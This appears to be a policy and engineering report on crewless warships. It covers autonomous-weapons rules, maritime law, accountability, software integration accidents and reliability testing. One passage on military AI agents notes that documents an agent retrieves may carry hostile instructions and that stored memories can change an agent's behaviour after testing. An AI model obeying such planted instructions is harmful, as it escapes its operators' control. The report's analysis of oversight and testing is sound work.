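On 5 June the White House issued NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum requires AI for national security to be designed to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a vessel that has lost its link. The drafters of the update could therefore forbid such a vessel to use AI for anything dangerous while it is out of contact, or they could argue that its preset limits and automatic return make it controllable by design.

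NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. If a satellite network counted as part of such a system, this requirement would apply to Starlink, which the American military relies on.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises to preserve clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. The memorandum's sentence on holding commanders accountable concerns civil liberties, free speech and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

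The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new directive by early December, so its contents are unknown and the 2023 text remains in force. Congress may learn of a new version before the public does, because of the 30-day rule. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

CSIS has proposed that the update treat the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system. This would address a weakness, because a program that ranks targets for 20 vessels could determine which targets the crews look at without belonging to any one weapon. But a definition that broad could also bring ordinary planning software under senior review, which might leave reviewers too little time for the weapons that most need review.

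### A new command, and doubts about the old guidelines

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own component. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial capability.

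Accounts differ on what the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but the special buying and budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate must also confirm the commander. A Senate committee has included a similar command in its draft of the annual defence bill.

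The Pentagon's announcements about the command do not change who approves autonomous weapons. However, the command's job will be to field uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, which will probably put pressure on the officials who conduct the reviews.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon already applies its AI guidelines unevenly. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for one of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

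Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a memo and are not binding, and not every project was a weapon. Still, monitoring is one of the things senior officials must verify before they let an autonomous weapon into service, so it is worrying that three project officials could not say whether their projects would have any monitoring.

### Britain and the United Nations

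British policy is closer to the American position than British ministers sometimes imply. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits beforehand. Under this policy, a crewless escort could therefore fire without live approval if people had set suitable limits. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Britain has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, and so disagrees with the states that want a treaty.

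Those states argued their case at the review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

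The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because states had discussed the subject for over a decade without agreeing to write anything, but the result could be voluntary guidelines.

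The number of states that support limits on autonomous weapons depends on the proposal. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a call to negotiate an instrument. About 100 states in Geneva wanted a binding instrument quickly. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 that have called for a complete pre-emptive ban.

### The case for letting weapons decide more

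Supporters of wider delegation start from the time available. By the figures in the previous section, a ship has about 47 seconds to decide on missiles that fly at 300 metres per second. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he or she can approve four, and an enemy who sends ten gets six through. (One approval can cover the whole group, but only if somebody recognises the group in time.)

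They add that jamming makes live human approval impossible in the places where crewless vessels would be most useful. A rule requiring approval would let the enemy disable the fleet's weapons by jamming its links. American officials have said rivals may compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly select targets without a communications link.

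In a 2018 paper, the US government argued on humanitarian grounds that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A machine has no fear of dying, so it can wait for better evidence before it fires, if its owner is willing to lose it.

### The case for a person's approval

Those who want a person to approve each strike argue that recognising a target is only part of the decision. The law of war also requires an attacker to spare civilians, to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. A classifier can correctly identify an enemy missile boat but fail to detect that its crew is surrendering or that a ferry has moved in behind it.

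Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon uses Anthropic's models on classified networks, but the two fell out over this position. Better models could weaken the argument about reliability, though not the argument that humans should decide.

Supporters of human approval can also accept automatic defence against missiles and still insist that a person authorise attacks. A boat hunting a ship can usually wait for a decision. If it loses the target while waiting, the navy misses an opportunity, whereas a mistaken strike could kill a crew or widen a war.

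### The case for a treaty

Treaty supporters object that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the Red Cross's view that this unpredictability makes it hard to obey the rules protecting civilians. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls such weapons "morally repugnant".

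Supporters of a treaty also doubt that national policies will hold. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. A government can rewrite or waive its own directive, while a treaty would bind later governments and rival states. The UN human rights office also warns that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

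According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. The figure is strong evidence of how fast cheap drones spread, but weaker evidence about autonomy because it counts drones of every kind.

Most of these groups propose something short of a total ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles would stay legal but face restrictions. The Red Cross's proposed restrictions include human supervision and the ability to intervene in time, so a crewless vessel that had lost contact with its operators would not be allowed to fire.

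### Where the three sides disagree about facts

| Disputed fact | What supporters of delegation expect | What supporters of approval or a treaty expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software tell targets from civilians in war? | At least as well as a tired crew | Not in situations its makers did not foresee | No navy has published error rates for such a weapon in combat |
| Does a person's approval catch mistakes? | Often not | Yes, with enough time and independent information | People approved the shots at Iran Air 655, the Tornado and the jets in the Red Sea, but the mistakes that people prevent seldom get an inquiry |
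| How often will links fail when a shot cannot wait? | Often | Seldom, except in self-defence | Drones in Ukraine often lose contact near the target, but there is little data for ships |
| Would a treaty restrain rivals? | No, because they would cheat | Enough to slow the spread | Several European states have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine |

Cheating on rules that require human control would be easy because a weapon's degree of autonomy can be a software setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that its operator must still approve each attack. An inspector could not tell from examining the drone whether its owner would still require that approval in a war. Inspectors could check records and approval procedures instead, if a state let them in.

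The evidence for letting machines decide when to fire is best for missile defence, where waiting for a person to decide can mean losing the ship and the targets are rarely people. It is much weaker for attacks on crewed vessels. Better data could change these judgements, but it would not resolve Guterres's moral objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

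Rules on weapons do not settle the legal status of the vessel itself. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer on the official service list, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of it, including this definition, as customary law.

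A navy can easily own a crewless vessel and mark its hull, and an officer ashore can plausibly command it, but the crew requirement is harder to meet. On a narrow reading, "manned" means that people are aboard, so Defiant, which has no room for anyone, could never be a warship. A broad reading counts sailors at a control station anywhere as the crew. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook for commanders takes the broad view, but no international court has ruled on the question.

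The purpose of the definition supports the broad reading. The definition comes from 1907 rules on converting merchant ships into warships, which followed the abolition of privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack an enemy. States wanted anyone who used force at sea to answer to a government through a chain of command. Sailors who operate a vessel remotely under naval discipline meet that aim, but civilian contractors doing the same job might not, which matters for navies that rely on manufacturers to run their vessels.

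The broad reading is harder to defend the more the software controls the vessel. A vessel that loses contact for an hour still has a commanding officer and a crew, just as a captain who falls asleep is still the captain. If nobody controls a vessel from departure to return, it is difficult to say who its crew is. The software cannot be the crew, because it cannot be subject to military discipline.

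### What depends on the answer

A government vessel can be immune without being a warship. On the high seas, warships are immune from the jurisdiction of other states, but so are ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. When the Iranian warship seized the two American drone boats in 2022, the United States could therefore object without proving that they were warships. It still had to treat them as ships, a term the convention does not define. The same problem arose in 2016, when China's navy took an American underwater glider near the Philippines. The United States called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, and China returned it five days later without accepting that description.

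Warship status matters more for the use of force because, by long-standing custom, only warships may attack at sea or stop and search merchant ships in wartime. If a crewless vessel with missiles is not a warship, an enemy could argue that its attacks are unlawful even when its targets are legitimate.

Navies can avoid the problem for some vessels. The Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas can count as weapons, much like torpedoes, which do not need a crew. A small boat that works close to a crewed warship might count as part of that ship's equipment. Neither argument suits a 500-ton vessel that patrols alone for a month and fires missiles that it can reload. For that vessel, a navy should have a named commanding officer and a uniformed remote crew before the first shot, however lawyers eventually interpret "manned".

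### The lookout

The COLREGs apply to a crewless vessel whether or not it is a warship. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other suitable means, so that it can fully assess the risk of collision. The rules let navies adapt lights and signals on ships of special construction, but make no exception for the lookout.

Rule 5 requires a lookout by sight and hearing. Read strictly, that could mean human eyes and ears aboard, which would make every crewless voyage a breach. A more practical reading lets a person ashore keep the lookout through cameras and microphones. The vessel would then breach the rule whenever the video froze, and because video needs a fast link, it would be the first thing lost to jamming.

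Only software can keep a lookout throughout a voyage without contact, and the strongest argument for accepting it is that Rule 5 aims at a full appraisal of the situation. Software does not meet that aim if it mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy, as the AI models in the harbour study tended to do. Navies that rely on software should therefore have to prove that it detects small boats, sound signals and flags about as well as a competent sailor, and the distances that prototypes have covered do not prove this.

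A vessel also cannot avoid its duties by declaring itself "not under command", the status that obliges other vessels to keep clear. That status is for ships that cannot manoeuvre because of some exceptional circumstance, so a vessel that has lost its operator but can still steer does not qualify.

The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships does not bind navies, and the safety convention behind it excludes warships. The code could still matter in court, because if merchant operators follow it and a navy's vessel falls well short of it, the owner of a damaged ship will cite it as a measure of good seamanship. The drafters also agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may be ashore. This gives some support to the view that a warship's captain can be ashore too, although the code cannot change Article 29.

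### Who answers for a collision

If one of the US Navy's new medium crewless vessels lost its link at night, failed to detect a wooden fishing boat and sank it, the state would be the easiest party to hold responsible. The American Public Vessels Act lets the boat's owner sue the US government in peacetime, although a foreign owner can do so only if their country allows Americans to bring similar claims. The court would consider whether the vessel broke the COLREGs and how far each side was at fault, as it would after any other collision.

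The officer in charge could face discipline for errors such as sending the vessel out with a faulty radar. If the vessel was in good order and the officer had followed every procedure, punishment would be unfair and would not fix the software.

The manufacturer might be at fault, but American courts can protect a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Navy's marketplace may weaken this defence, because the Navy sets requirements such as range and speed while each company designs its own software. A company that wrote its own detection thresholds would find it hard to argue that the Navy had specified them.

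### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, whether or not their weapons are autonomous. Holding a person criminally responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to hit civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. But if the officer honestly expected the weapon to hit a warship and it hit civilians instead, the officer is usually not guilty of a war crime.

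Command responsibility does not fully close this gap. Under this doctrine, commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Just Security points out that if the drones in its example attacked scattered tanks unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible.

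Human approval has not guaranteed accountability. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, victims' families sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law bars lawsuits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. Investigators could at least question the ship's captain about what he believed and why.

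After a strike by an autonomous vessel, investigators would have to reconstruct the decision from the vessel's settings and logs. Navies could make this easier by recording who set each limit on area, time and target, what that person knew, and which officials approved the weapon. If the vessel attacked outside its limits, investigators would look first at the software and the people who tested it. If it attacked within them, they would ask whether the officer who set them should have foreseen that civilians might be in the area.

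## Joining the software to the platform, and testing the result

A vessel can act outside its limits even when every program aboard works as its maker intended, because the fault may lie in how the programs connect. A typical crewless boat has four layers of equipment and software:

| Layer | What it does | Typical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel control | Moves the throttle, gears and rudder, and reports what they are doing | The boatbuilder |
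| Navigation | Estimates the boat's position, tracks other vessels and chooses a safe course and speed | A software company |
| Mission software | Decides which area to search, or which of several boats goes where | Another software company, or the navy itself |
| Payload | Does the job the boat was sent for, with a camera, sonar or weapon | A sensor or weapons maker |

Few companies are good at all four layers. A boatyard understands engines, while a software company can sell the same navigation program for many hulls. Buying the layers separately also lets a navy replace poor software without scrapping the boat, but somebody then has to make them work together. Saronic avoids part of this problem by building both its boats and their software, but its customers then depend on one company for both.

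### How a boat that should be still starts to move

Suppose the navigation program sets engine power on a scale from 0 (full astern) through 50 (stop) to 100 (full ahead), but the engine controller, made by another firm, uses 0 for stop and 100 for full ahead. When the navigation program sends 50 to keep the boat still, the boat moves off at half power. Careful organisations make errors like this too. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because a contractor's software reported the push of the thrusters in pound-force seconds, while NASA's software was written for newton-seconds.

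A delayed message can also make a boat move after it has been ordered to stop. Suppose the program orders 15 knots (nearly 8 metres a second) and, half a minute later, orders a stop. If a network fault delays the first order until after the second, a controller that obeys whichever order arrived last will set the boat moving at 15 knots. A time stamp on each order lets the controller discard old ones, provided the clocks on both computers agree.

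Boats also need a rule for which command takes priority. If the controller follows the most recent command, and the navigation program sends "8 knots" ten times a second, the program will override an operator's "stop" within a tenth of a second. The usual remedy is a fixed ranking, in which a switch on the hull overrides a nearby handset, the handset overrides the control station, and the control station overrides the software.

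In all three cases each program could pass its own maker's tests. The error appears only when engineers run the programs together.

### The towed boat, June 2025

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing crewless boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. One crewless boat accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him and he declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that the crewless boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, and it would not confirm the type of boat. Four people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built the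 crewless boat.

Katrina Manson gives the fullest account of the accident in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Pentagon was testing BlackSea's small boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), with software from L3Harris and Anduril. The boat in the accident ran L3Harris's software. Its engine was in neutral and its autonomy mode was off, as the safety rules required until it was well out to sea. Then an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode.

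In autonomy mode, the crewless boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped away from the towboat while still tied to it, then swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. The crewless boat then turned towards him in the water, for reasons nobody has explained, and the captain of another towboat steered between them. A third boat picked up the man in the water about three minutes after the trouble began.

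The 80-metre rule, though sensible in open water, was dangerous under tow and would explain the first lurch. On a tow rope of, say, 20 metres, the boat could never get as far away as the rule required, so the software could have kept driving it to increase the distance.

After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The operator may have been responsible for the wrong command, but the design was also at fault because it let one mistaken message from the dock start a boat under tow.

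### The collision, July 2025

A few weeks later, one crewless boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats, but did not say which one had stalled. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by its appearance as Saronic's Corsair and the one that hit it as BlackSea's GARC.

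Some of the claims about the two accidents are much better supported than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A moving crewless boat hit a stationary one | Video, which two sources verified for Reuters |
| The GARC hit the Corsair | The Maritime Executive's identification from the video, which fits a GARC number visible in it |
| A software problem had stopped the stationary boat | Reuters, without a named source |
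| An accidental command started the towed boat | The Navy, on the record |
| The towed boat was a GARC running L3Harris software | Manson's book. Unnamed sources also told Reuters it was a BlackSea boat |
| Both accidents involved software failures, human error and poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software | One unnamed person with direct knowledge, in Reuters |

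The last claim matters most for anyone joining one firm's software to another's boat, but it has the least support. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment.

It is also unclear why the GARC failed to avoid the Corsair. A drifting boat hardly moves, so it is among the easiest obstacles to predict. The GARC's sensors may have missed it, or its collision avoidance may have been off. The Maritime Executive notes that a GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, so the video alone cannot show whether software was steering.

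After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision, and the company says it stands behind its product. Anduril's Lattice software also had trouble. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that, after one exercise, military personnel spent the night towing in boats that used Lattice. Four sailors wrote that unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

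### A common language for the parts

The US Navy addresses mismatched software with the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), a set of standard messages for crewless boats and submarines. Wilhelm (2023) explains in a Navy presentation, *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, that programs aboard share a message bus, a common channel where one program publishes data such as the boat's position and any program that needs the data subscribes to it. The standard sorts the messages into eight groups, including manoeuvring, engineering, communications and situational awareness. Because the messages are standard, a new sonar doesn't need a special connection to each firm's navigation program.

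Without a standard, the Navy develops a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, payload and control station. Five boats, six payloads and three control stations would need 90 solutions. With a standard, each of the 14 products has to be made compliant only once. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* presents an adapter for small boats with cheap open-source controllers, so that their owners don't have to rewrite the controllers. However, the adapter has to translate between two sets of messages, which adds another place where units could be confused.

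Wilhelm says that UMAA is "NOT 'plug and play'" and that full interoperability takes further engineering. A standard can define what a speed order means, but the people assembling the boat still have to make sure that orders arrive in time and that a stop order overrides any other. UMAA also covers only the software aboard, while the operator's control station belongs to a separate project, the Common Control System. The accidental message from the dock crossed this kind of boundary.

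The Navy has combined both projects in a package called Leviathan, which contains the Common Control System, autonomy software built to version 6.0 of UMAA, automatic target recognition and perception tools. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* relays the Navy's announcement that eight small prototype boats ran on Leviathan with minimal human input, and its claim that one operator can manage several vessels. The announcement appears to describe the demonstration that the Navy's office for crewless vessels praised on LinkedIn in April 2025. Reuters reported that a senior Pentagon aide replied to the post by suggesting that the program duplicated other work, then added that he had "a feeling that there are changes in this program's future". The demonstration is decent evidence that boats can share the Navy's software, but their reliability is hard to judge because the announcement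 does not report how long they ran or how often people stepped in.

The US Air Force separates the layers more strictly for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crewless jets that will accompany fighters. It buys the first aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and their mission software from RTX and Shield AI, and a government-owned interface connects the software to the aircraft. The flight-control software keeps the jet stable and within its speed and turning limits. The mission software only requests manoeuvres, so a tactical mistake need not make the jet crash. Boats could benefit from the same arrangement. For example, vessel control could reject every order to move while a switch on the hull is set to "under tow", whatever the navigation program requests.

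### From the simulator to the sea

Engineers usually begin testing in simulation, where a program can go through thousands of encounters overnight without endangering anyone. Next comes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which they connect the boat's real computers to the simulated sea. This should expose the throttle and timing errors described above, because real messages pass between real machines. Sea trials follow. A Navy presentation by Rothgeb (2020) describes a laboratory that offers all three kinds of testing.

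A simulator contains only what its makers thought of. A simulated test of collision avoidance would probably leave out a tow rope, or an operator who sends the wrong message from a dock. Sea trials add real waves and equipment, but engineers who know the system well often run them and work around its quirks without mentioning it. In operational testing, ordinary sailors use the vessel under realistic conditions. This is usually the slowest of these methods, but it is the best for finding out whether people can use the system.

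The two interceptor boats that Huntington Ingalls delivered to the Marine Corps went through company demonstrations, government-led assessments of the autonomy software, and tests in rough water and in degraded conditions, according to Marine Technology News' *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit concluded that the boats had met their main technical goals and could move towards production. The company's announcement gives no count of failures or human interventions, so outsiders cannot judge by what margin they passed.

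### What clean test hours prove

When a system runs for n hours without failing, testers can use the reliability formula from the section on engines to put an upper limit on its failure rate. At a steady rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(-λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour, or that the mean time between failures is at least about n/3 hours.

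Huntington Ingalls claims more than 2,200 hours for its navigation software in government-led tests. Even if nothing went wrong in any of them, they would show only a mean of roughly 730 hours between failures:

| Test | Hours | Failures assumed | Mean time between failures shown, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One qualifying run in the Navy's 2026 trials | 26 | 0 | About 9 hours |
| A week of continuous running | 168 | 0 | 56 hours |
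| Huntington Ingalls' government-led tests | 2,200 | 0 | About 730 hours |
| The same tests with one failure | 2,200 | 1 | About 460 hours |
| Huntington Ingalls' claimed total | 12,000 | 0 | 4,000 hours |
| What it takes to show one year | 26,280 | 0 | 8,760 hours |

The week in the second row is how long Saronic tested its Corsair in January 2026, according to Marine Link's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026). Any of these boats may be far more reliable than the last column indicates, since it gives only what can be proved from the hours alone.

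Testers have to define what qualifies as a failure before they start counting. Thirty vessels at sea add up to 720 vessel-hours a day, so if each had a failure every 730 hours, the Navy's new fleet of medium vessels would have about one a day. That would be tolerable if a program crashed and restarted within a second, but not if a vessel steered into a ferry.

The test result is weaker evidence in new waters because risk depends on the number of close encounters rather than the hours at sea. Suppose the 2,200 failure-free hours included 60 close encounters. The record then shows a failure rate below 5% per encounter (3/60). That limit would allow one failure every 200 days on an open ocean with one encounter every ten days, but one every day in a busy strait with 20 encounters a day.

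A software update causes a similar problem because, strictly, hours run on the old version don't count towards the new one. Eight boats running day and night would need eleven and a half days to build up 2,200 hours again, so a company that updates its software every week would never reach that total.

A change to the camera software needn't invalidate everything engineers know about the rudder. They can rerun old tests on the new version and concentrate on the part that changed. But the change can still affect vessel control, even if the engineers didn't touch that code. If the updated camera software reports twice as many objects, the extra messages could slow the bus until throttle orders arrive late and the boat stops too late. Keeping the layers separate makes this less likely, and hardware-in-the-loop tests can check for it overnight.

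### What auditors found in the Navy's testing

In *Navy Shipbuilding* (15 January 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined test plans for nine Navy shipbuilding programmes and found that operational testing tends to finish too late to influence what the Navy buys. More than half of the Columbia-class submarines, for example, will be on contract by the time the Navy expects to complete initial operational testing of the first one. With testing this late, sailors may discover a ship's limits on its first deployment.

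Navy test officials also told the auditors that older testing practices amounted to working through a checklist of specifications written years earlier. A system could pass without meeting the fleet's needs. The Navy has since adopted a mission-based approach, but it still finalizes most requirements long before construction begins.

GAO made three recommendations:

| Problem | Recommendation | Navy's response |
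|---|---|---|
| Fleet organisations have little or no part in planning tests for several surface ships | Give them consistent representation | Disagreed |
| The ship used for dangerous self-defence tests is ageing, with no clear replacement | Decide how to keep that ability | Partly agreed |
| Each programme pays for its own digital test tools, so few tools serve the whole Navy | Make one plan for investing in them | Agreed |

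The first disagreement is partly about who represents sailors. Officials from the Navy's independent test force said that they do, but fleet officials said they had little contact with the test planners. The fleet has the better case where threats change quickly, because its crews face those threats.

The ageing test ship is the Paul F. Foster, a former destroyer that the Navy operates by remote control with nobody aboard. It lets testers try out defences against missiles at ranges too dangerous for a crew. Crewless warships could remove some of the difficulty of such tests, because the Navy can put the actual vessel in danger. But the Navy can still buy vessels before it learns enough about how they perform, as it did when it ordered 30 medium vessels based on qualifying runs of about 26 hours.

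### AI agents that change after the test

Testing is harder still if the software changes by itself. The AI agents that the Pentagon wants for battle management are language models with memory and access to other software. The Pentagon launched Agent Network, its project to develop them, in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can support that promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices, all of which hold less well for agents.

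Test results can stop being valid even when nobody has changed the software. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with the sensor reports. After a month, its behaviour depends on memories that did not exist during the test, but because the software version is the same, nothing triggers a new test. The officer taking over the watch also cannot tell which parts of the picture came from a sensor and which the agent inferred.

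The 3/n rule also assumes that repeated trials are independent. An agent's early choices shape its later ones, and if it remembers earlier runs, a mistake in one run can cause another in the next. Even without such memory, small errors add up over a long task.

Testers can't set all of an agent's inputs in advance, because the agent chooses which sources to consult, and a document it retrieves may contain hostile instructions. They also can't always tell from the output whether the agent made the right decision. If it moves a task to the top of the list, the new list looks the same whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent.

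Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims such as "the system is safe" lack support, but that testers could support narrower claims as methods mature. They could test an agent for a defined mission, enforce hard limits while it runs, and measure how much its answers vary between identical runs. Test evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

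The expiry date seems the most useful of these ideas, since it works even if nobody notices that the agent has changed. Wiping the agent's memory after each watch would be simpler, but the memory is the reason for having the agent. Richard and colleagues deduced most of their warnings from how agents and tests work. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified or informal practice may already fill some gaps. Their concerns apply much less to a collision-avoidance program that keeps no memory between voyages.

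### Code that AI has written

AI used to write a vessel's ordinary software can also introduce errors, even before the vessel has any AI aboard. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new Pentagon rules, which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourage the use of AI in writing software but treat the code it generates as "unverified input". That code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result.

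Deciding which functions are critical is difficult. A change to how a camera reports contacts may look harmless and still slow the messages that stop the boat. Reviewers may also struggle with the volume of code. If an AI tool produces 6,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 an hour, each day's output takes 20 hours to review.

The review requirement extends to automated tests written by AI, according to MeriTalk. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly treats 50 as half power could write both the faulty code and a test that the code passes. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, they can then search for it in everything that model wrote.

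The same rules direct the Pentagon to reuse existing software before developing more. Reused code has a track record, but only in the system it came from. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because guidance code from the Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

### Intruders, false updates and captured boats

The message bus makes components easy to connect, but it could also let an intruder deliberately send wrong commands to all of them from one place. If any program may publish any message, somebody who breaks into a camera's computer can order the engine to start. Designers can limit this risk by letting each program send only the messages it needs to, and by keeping payloads such as cameras on a separate network from the throttle and rudder.

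Updates need protection because the same file may go to the whole fleet. A cryptographic signature lets a boat reject an update that someone altered on the way. It offers no protection if an attacker altered the code before the company signed it. This happened in 2020 to the American software firm SolarWinds, whose signed updates carried an intruder's code to thousands of customers. A navy can install each update on a few boats first, watch them, and keep the previous version aboard. Trying the update on a few boats also catches accidental errors, but it delays urgent repairs.

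An enemy that captures a crewless boat has time to search it for secrets. Sailors on a crewed ship can destroy codes and equipment before surrendering, but a crewless boat has to do this automatically. Giving each boat its own encryption keys, which operators ashore can cancel, keeps one capture from exposing the other boats' communications. Storing little secret data aboard also limits what the enemy can learn.

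The recognition software is harder to protect, since the boat cannot work without it. An enemy with a copy can try out disguises and manoeuvres until one fools it, and the same trick will probably work on every boat with that version. Test results from before the capture then become a less reliable guide to how the software will perform in battle, even though the code is unchanged. If the enemy returns the boat, as Iran did with the two American vessels it seized in 2022, the navy should assume it has been tampered with and rebuild its software before reconnecting it to the fleet.

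### How long to test before fielding

The case for fielding boats quickly is stronger than the accidents suggest, because sailors find uses and faults that a test plan leaves out. Defense News (2026) reports that the Navy has turned the GARC from a boat with a limited purpose into one for escort and surveillance. It also reports that a Navy unit used GARCs in a NATO exercise in 2026. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 by August 2025. If 100 boats each ran for ten hours a week, they would pass 2,200 hours in just over two weeks, faster than a trial would. Those hours would count as evidence only if crews reported every failure and the boats ran the same software.

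Long testing can leave a boat outdated, because after five years of trials it may face jammers and drones that did not exist when the trials began. Ukraine went to war with simpler boats, mostly remote-controlled and costing about $250,000 each, and improved them as it fought. According to Reuters, the American craft cost up to a few million dollars each and are intended for the more ambitious task of moving in swarms without human command.

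The people at risk from a crewless boat are the ones around it, such as a towboat captain or a fishing crew who never agreed to take part in a test. Unlike a worn bearing, which stops one boat, a programming error is present in every boat with that version of the software, and the right conditions could trigger it in all of them on the same day.

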